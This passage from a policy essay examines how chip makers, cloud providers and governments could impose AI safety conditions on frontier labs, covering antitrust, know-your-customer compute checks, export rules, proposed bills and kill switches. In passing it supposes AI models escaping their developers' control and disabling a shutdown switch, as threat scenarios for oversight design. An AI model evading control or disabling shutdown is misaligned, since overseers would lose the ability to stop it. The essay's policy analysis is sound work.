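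Only Congress can rule out private suits. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the proposal has gone into an annual defence bill. Three cloud providers could perhaps use it to warn each other about an escaped agent, but not to agree on what to do about the lab, because it covers only information sharing. By October, the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Koenig, 2026, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

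All of this concerns what labs may do with each other. Nobody appears to have asked for relief for the suppliers.

### Safer alone, stronger together

A supplier that sets a safety condition on its own has a fairly strong legal position, but the lab can switch to a supplier with laxer terms. If all the large suppliers agreed on the same condition, the lab would have no alternative, and that would make the agreement vulnerable to an antitrust challenge. The gas utilities' refusal hurt Radiant Burners because its customers couldn't get gas elsewhere.

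Nvidia supplies nearly every lab, so it could impose safety conditions without anyone's agreement. But the more a lab depends on Nvidia, the more likely a European court is to call it dominant and cite *Hilti*. A small cloud provider can refuse any lab it likes, partly because its refusal would have little effect.

Providers can best avoid the problem by each citing the same independent standard separately, though this is slow. Suppose Northfield adopts the EU chapter this year, and two larger providers follow when their own contracts come up for renewal in 2028 and 2030. Until then Northfield will be stricter than its competitors, and it can't ask them whether they intend to follow. It may lose only a few contracts this way while compute is scarce, but the losses would be harder to justify to shareholders in a glut.

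Suppliers are free to lobby together for a law. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways could campaign jointly for legislation intended to hurt the trucking industry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could therefore jointly ask Congress to require safety tests of any lab that rents a large cluster. Their lawyers would want them to discuss only what the law should say, not what each company plans to do until it passes.

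## Conditions that governments impose through suppliers

If Congress passed such a law, it could regulate the labs directly or make suppliers apply the rule to their customers. Governments often enlist private companies this way. Airlines must turn away passengers who fail an identity check, and banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The main proposals for compute copy the banks' duties, which are known as know-your-customer checks.

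### Banks as the model

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of compute to carry out these checks. The paper suggested applying them above a threshold set at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the most advanced models of the time. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of developers would have come near that threshold.

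Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would have to find out who owned and ran the company, check the answers against official registers, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and keep records. It would report to the government any customer that fitted a "high-risk" profile, for example because the source of its money was unclear. The government could order a provider to pause or end supply to a customer that broke the rules.

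Egan and Heim measured the threshold in operations because providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert that into operations without reading customers' data. They suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If Calder used Northfield's whole cluster for one training job, it would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days, as calculated earlier. The first warning would come after 29 days and the second after 46, leaving Northfield 12 days to finish its checks or cut Calder off. Northfield would start its checks much sooner, though, because a customer renting 50,000 chips would talk to its sales staff first.

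Safety practices played only a small part in this scheme. Leading AI companies had recently made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. If the government made these mandatory, providers could ask customers to confirm that they followed safe-development practices. Otherwise, the checks would mostly concern who the customer was.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim and Egan wrote with several others the next year, went further. Heim and colleagues gave compute providers four roles:

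- As securers, they protect a lab's model weights and data from theft.
- As record keepers, they store basic data on who used how much compute, which investigators could consult after an accident.
- As verifiers, they check that a customer's use of the machines matches what it has declared, for instance that it trained several small models and not one large one.
- As enforcers, they limit or withdraw compute when a customer breaks the rules.

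Depending on how strict the enforcement was, a provider could slow a customer's access until an approval came through, stop the one job that raised concern, reduce the customer's compute, or close the account and inform the authorities. In the strictest version, a lab would have to show that it had notified the government or obtained a licence before it could rent enough compute to train a frontier model. If the licence depended on how the lab tested its models, this would be a safety condition in the sense used here, except that the state would write it.

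The paper also proposes applying the rules to companies that use their own data centres, so that a lab couldn't avoid the rules by calling its compute "internal". A condition in a cloud contract can't cover compute that a lab owns.

Someone would also have to check that the providers comply. Egan and Heim point out that American banks mostly neglected their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid it.

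### What Washington did with the idea

Following President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any that trained a very large model. The rule would also have let the government make a provider cut off a foreign customer or a whole country, but only over a demonstrated pattern of malicious cyber activity. It would not have applied to American customers, including AI labs such as Anthropic.

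Critics thought the broad identity checks would do little to stop hackers while intruding on privacy and hurting American providers abroad. Biden left office without a final rule, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so he could have kept them, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have finished the rule.

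The department's next attempt, issued a week before Biden left office, was a chip export rule known as the AI diffusion rule. It let 18 close allies buy advanced chips almost freely, kept the tight restrictions on China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and capped sales to everyone else. Companies could buy more than the caps allowed if they met American standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, and reported regularly.

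Those standards are the closest an American compute rule has come to a practice condition on AI. Like the security duty that comes with American weapons, they set out how the buyer had to guard something. But they were meant to prevent smuggling and theft, and a company could have met all of them and still released a model it had never tested. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule as too burdensome.

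Since then the government has mostly bargained over particular chips. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. In January 2026 a new rule made it possible for Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200. Enough chips had to remain for American customers, the buyer had to screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory had to test the chips, but the rule did not require anyone to test the models that the buyer would train on them.

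More rules of this kind may follow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to put stricter chip export controls into the year-end defence bill. These controls also concern who gets the chips, as does Nvidia's own vetting of buyers in Asia.

In one exception, the government restricted AI models without involving suppliers. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of export restrictions, which the government lifted on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The models were very good at hacking. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, found it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had to rely on an export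 law to restrict them. He had a point, since export law governs sales to foreigners and a model might also be dangerous within the United States.

### What Nvidia signed in September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 would have been a natural place to put a duty on suppliers, because Jensen Huang signed it for Nvidia. The other signatories were Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and OpenAI's president.

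The accord has four layers, all of which concern a company's own models. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, to give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to put an independent committee of its board in charge. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the signatories as agreeing that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". On that wording, the lab rather than Nvidia is responsible for models the lab trains on Nvidia's chips.

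The other big suppliers did not commit to even this much. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon went to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord might still help a supplier later, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and Nvidia could require its customers to follow them. For now, a supplier has little to cite. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor and no single method of testing. A standard that Nvidia helped write would also carry more antitrust risk than one written by outsiders.

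### The proposals of autumn 2026

Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, soon asked for more. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes what each would involve:

1. A frontier company would assess the risks whenever it started to train a new model or use one internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
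2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
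5. Regulators would stop the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, and he doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

Anthropic is already trying parts of this. It has delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. The waiting period it plans to test on itself is only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

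The principles go well beyond a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report based on Politico's, reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. Nobody else in the government could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

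Congress has several other bills to choose from. The table sets them beside Anthropic's two proposals.

| Proposal | Which developers or models | What the government could stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate, 2025) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The release of a model that hasn't been through federal testing | Energy Department |
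| FRONTIER Act (House, July 2026) | Depends on the company's revenue and resources | Development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (both chambers, September 2026) | Models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | All training and new releases until safety rules exist, and superintelligence permanently | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
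| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Frontier models | Release or use, if the risk is imminent and very large | A federal judge |
| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | Frontier companies | Training, internal use or release | Regulators |

The details of the three bills come from Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

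Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the ban in the House, responded to Amodei's essay by repeating that Congress should outlaw AI that humans can't control. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the October draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Whether suppliers would still have a part

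As reported, none of these proposals gives chip makers or cloud providers a duty concerning American labs' safety, which regulators would oversee. Amodei would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres, which would require suppliers to check customers' nationality.

The bills would still work better with suppliers' help in some cases. Suppose a judge suspends one of Calder's models. Calder would normally obey, and Northfield wouldn't need to act. But if Calder refused, or had lost control of the model, Northfield could cut off Calder's compute. Heim and colleagues explain that a provider can easily close a customer's account, but can't pick out a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. Northfield would therefore have to shut down everything Calder ran on its machines, including the model a hospital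 uses. For that reason, the order should go to Calder, with Northfield as a last resort. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced in July with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make developers keep their own means of shutting down their systems. A second switch outside the lab would be useful if a model had disabled the first.

Suppliers could also look for undeclared training runs, which would help enforce the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds in two of the bills.

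Suppliers could do almost nothing to enforce Amodei's last two principles. Northfield can't measure a model's capabilities from a power meter. It also couldn't tell whether Calder was obeying the 60-day wait, since a model helping to design its successor looks much like a model answering customers' questions or doing the safety work the rule would allow. Capability is a better guide to danger than compute, so Amodei is probably right to prefer it, but relying on it moves the job of checking from suppliers to the evaluators inside the lab.

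### Legitimacy, and the risk of other ends

A statute has the better claim to legitimacy because elected legislators vote for it and a lab can challenge it in court. It also covers labs that own their chips, and it would provide the representative process that Hussain asked for and that almost no company can offer.

Officials created the diffusion rule, the 15% deal and the June restrictions without new legislation, using powers that Congress had given them for other purposes. Heim and colleagues note that the main power over foreign cloud customers depends on the president declaring a national emergency, which must stay in force for as long as the rule does.

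Officials can also use their power over suppliers for purposes unrelated to safety. Taking 15% of Nvidia's sales is the mildest example, because it did nothing worse than raise money.

A more serious case came in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the administration banned it from Pentagon work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supplied most of Anthropic's compute. The formal order that followed was narrower. Still, the government had threatened a lab's supply because the lab kept a safeguard, which is the reverse of the aim of the proposals above.

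American courts offer labs some protection. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group claimed that a New York regulator had pressed insurance companies to drop it because she disliked its views. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead, and held that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf. A lab could rely on the ruling if the dispute was about what its model said. The ruling would help less if officials gave a technical reason that was hard to disprove.

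A supplier's own condition would be a check on the government only if the supplier were independent of it. Nvidia needs government export licences. In November 2026, Trump also lobbied its board directly before the board reinstated Huang, who had resigned as chief executive 11 days earlier. A company in that position is unlikely to defend a lab that the White House dislikes.

The worry that governments could use these powers for other ends is a good reason to prefer a narrow law to a broad one. Anthropic's October draft is narrow because only one department can act, and only with a judge's approval and on stated grounds. Anthropic would benefit from these limits, having spent most of June with two models switched off, but they are sensible for any lab. The requirement that a risk be *imminent* is harder to defend, since evidence of that may arrive too late to prevent a disaster.

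### Competence and verification

A government can become more competent than a supplier over time because it can hire testers, license others, and use secret intelligence about weapons. The 2025 Senate bill provides for some classified tests, which Northfield could never run. But Egan and Heim warned that new regulators would know less than the companies they regulate and might come to depend on them, and they wanted the government to bring in outside experts from the start.

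Anthropic's October draft would let labs pay the independent evaluators, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator that hopes for next year's contract may still be lenient, as with ships' classification societies.

The state has a clearer advantage in verification, because it can demand evidence. Under Northfield's clause, the reviewer sees only what Calder agreed to show, and the worst penalty Calder faces is losing its chips. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the proposed ban would require companies to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities, and that executives who broke it could face up to 20 years in prison. A prison term may be excessive, but a lab would find it hard to treat as a routine business expense.

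Regulators would still want the suppliers' records, which are hard for a lab to falsify. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, which would keep most commercial data from the government. Foreign customers have some reason to care about this limit, since the paper notes that an American intelligence court process gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022.

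### Antitrust, speed and reach abroad

Suppliers that carry out a statute run little antitrust risk, as the last section explained. A government can also combine information that competitors can't safely share. Suppose Calder trains one model in two stages, with 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations on Northfield's machines and 0.6 × 10²⁶ on a rival provider's. Neither provider sees a run above 10²⁶, although the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. Egan and Heim thought that providers should share information to catch this, but worried that antitrust law might stop them, and asked the authorities for guidance. If both providers reported to the Commerce Department, it could add the two stages together.

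Suppliers could, in principle, impose conditions faster than Congress. Northfield could put a safety clause in the next contract it signs, whereas Congress has had the Senate testing bill since 2025 and had passed no federal AI law by the November 2026 midterm elections. Those elections gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has dismissed calls for strict regulation, and one of his executive orders rules out compulsory licensing before release. But he also signed an accord stating that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law, so he could perhaps accept a modest law.

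Once a statute passes, it can bind every lab on the same day. Northfield's clause would reach Calder only when a contract came up for signing or renewal, which for some labs will not happen until the 2030s. The events of June suggest that a government with a suitable power can act within days.

The comparison is closer for sales abroad. US export law applies to American chips almost anywhere they go, a reach no contract can match. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, suggested that the United States sell its best chips only to buyers who accept minimum safety standards. Heim and colleagues discuss a version for countries, a "club" whose members get the chips if they adopt proper oversight of compute. The diffusion rule had roughly this structure, but with security standards instead of safety standards.

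The paper also warns that countries that resent the terms may build their own supply, as Germany did with the Gepard shells. It warns too that countries with laxer rules may advertise themselves to labs that want to avoid the terms, as some countries do with low taxes. Privacy law is another obstacle, because European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. The paper suggests that providers report a customer to the customer's own government if that government is an ally.

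A supplier can avoid most of this diplomacy. Northfield could put the same clause in its contracts with labs in Paris and Tokyo, subject to European competition law, and neither government would have to agree. Chinese labs are mostly out of reach under either approach. A company can't attach safety conditions to chips that it isn't allowed to sell, and when the United States permitted some sales in 2026, it asked for other things instead.

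### If a contract and a law overlap

Labs could end up with both kinds of condition. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, interprets the whole proposal as a minimum. A contract could also require more than that minimum. To avoid duplicate tests, Northfield's clause could accept a government evaluator's verdict in place of the reviewer's wherever both assess the same things.

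Anthropic's October draft would bar other officials from suspending a model, but as reported it doesn't limit what suppliers may do. If it became law, the government would need a judge's approval and an imminent risk to more than 50 people to suspend Calder's model, whereas Northfield could halt Calder's training over a failed test that Calder hadn't remedied. Calder agreed to Northfield's terms, but an official who couldn't get a suspension from the judge might ask Northfield for one as a favour. A law that restricts who may suspend a model should also forbid officials to ask a supplier to do it for them.
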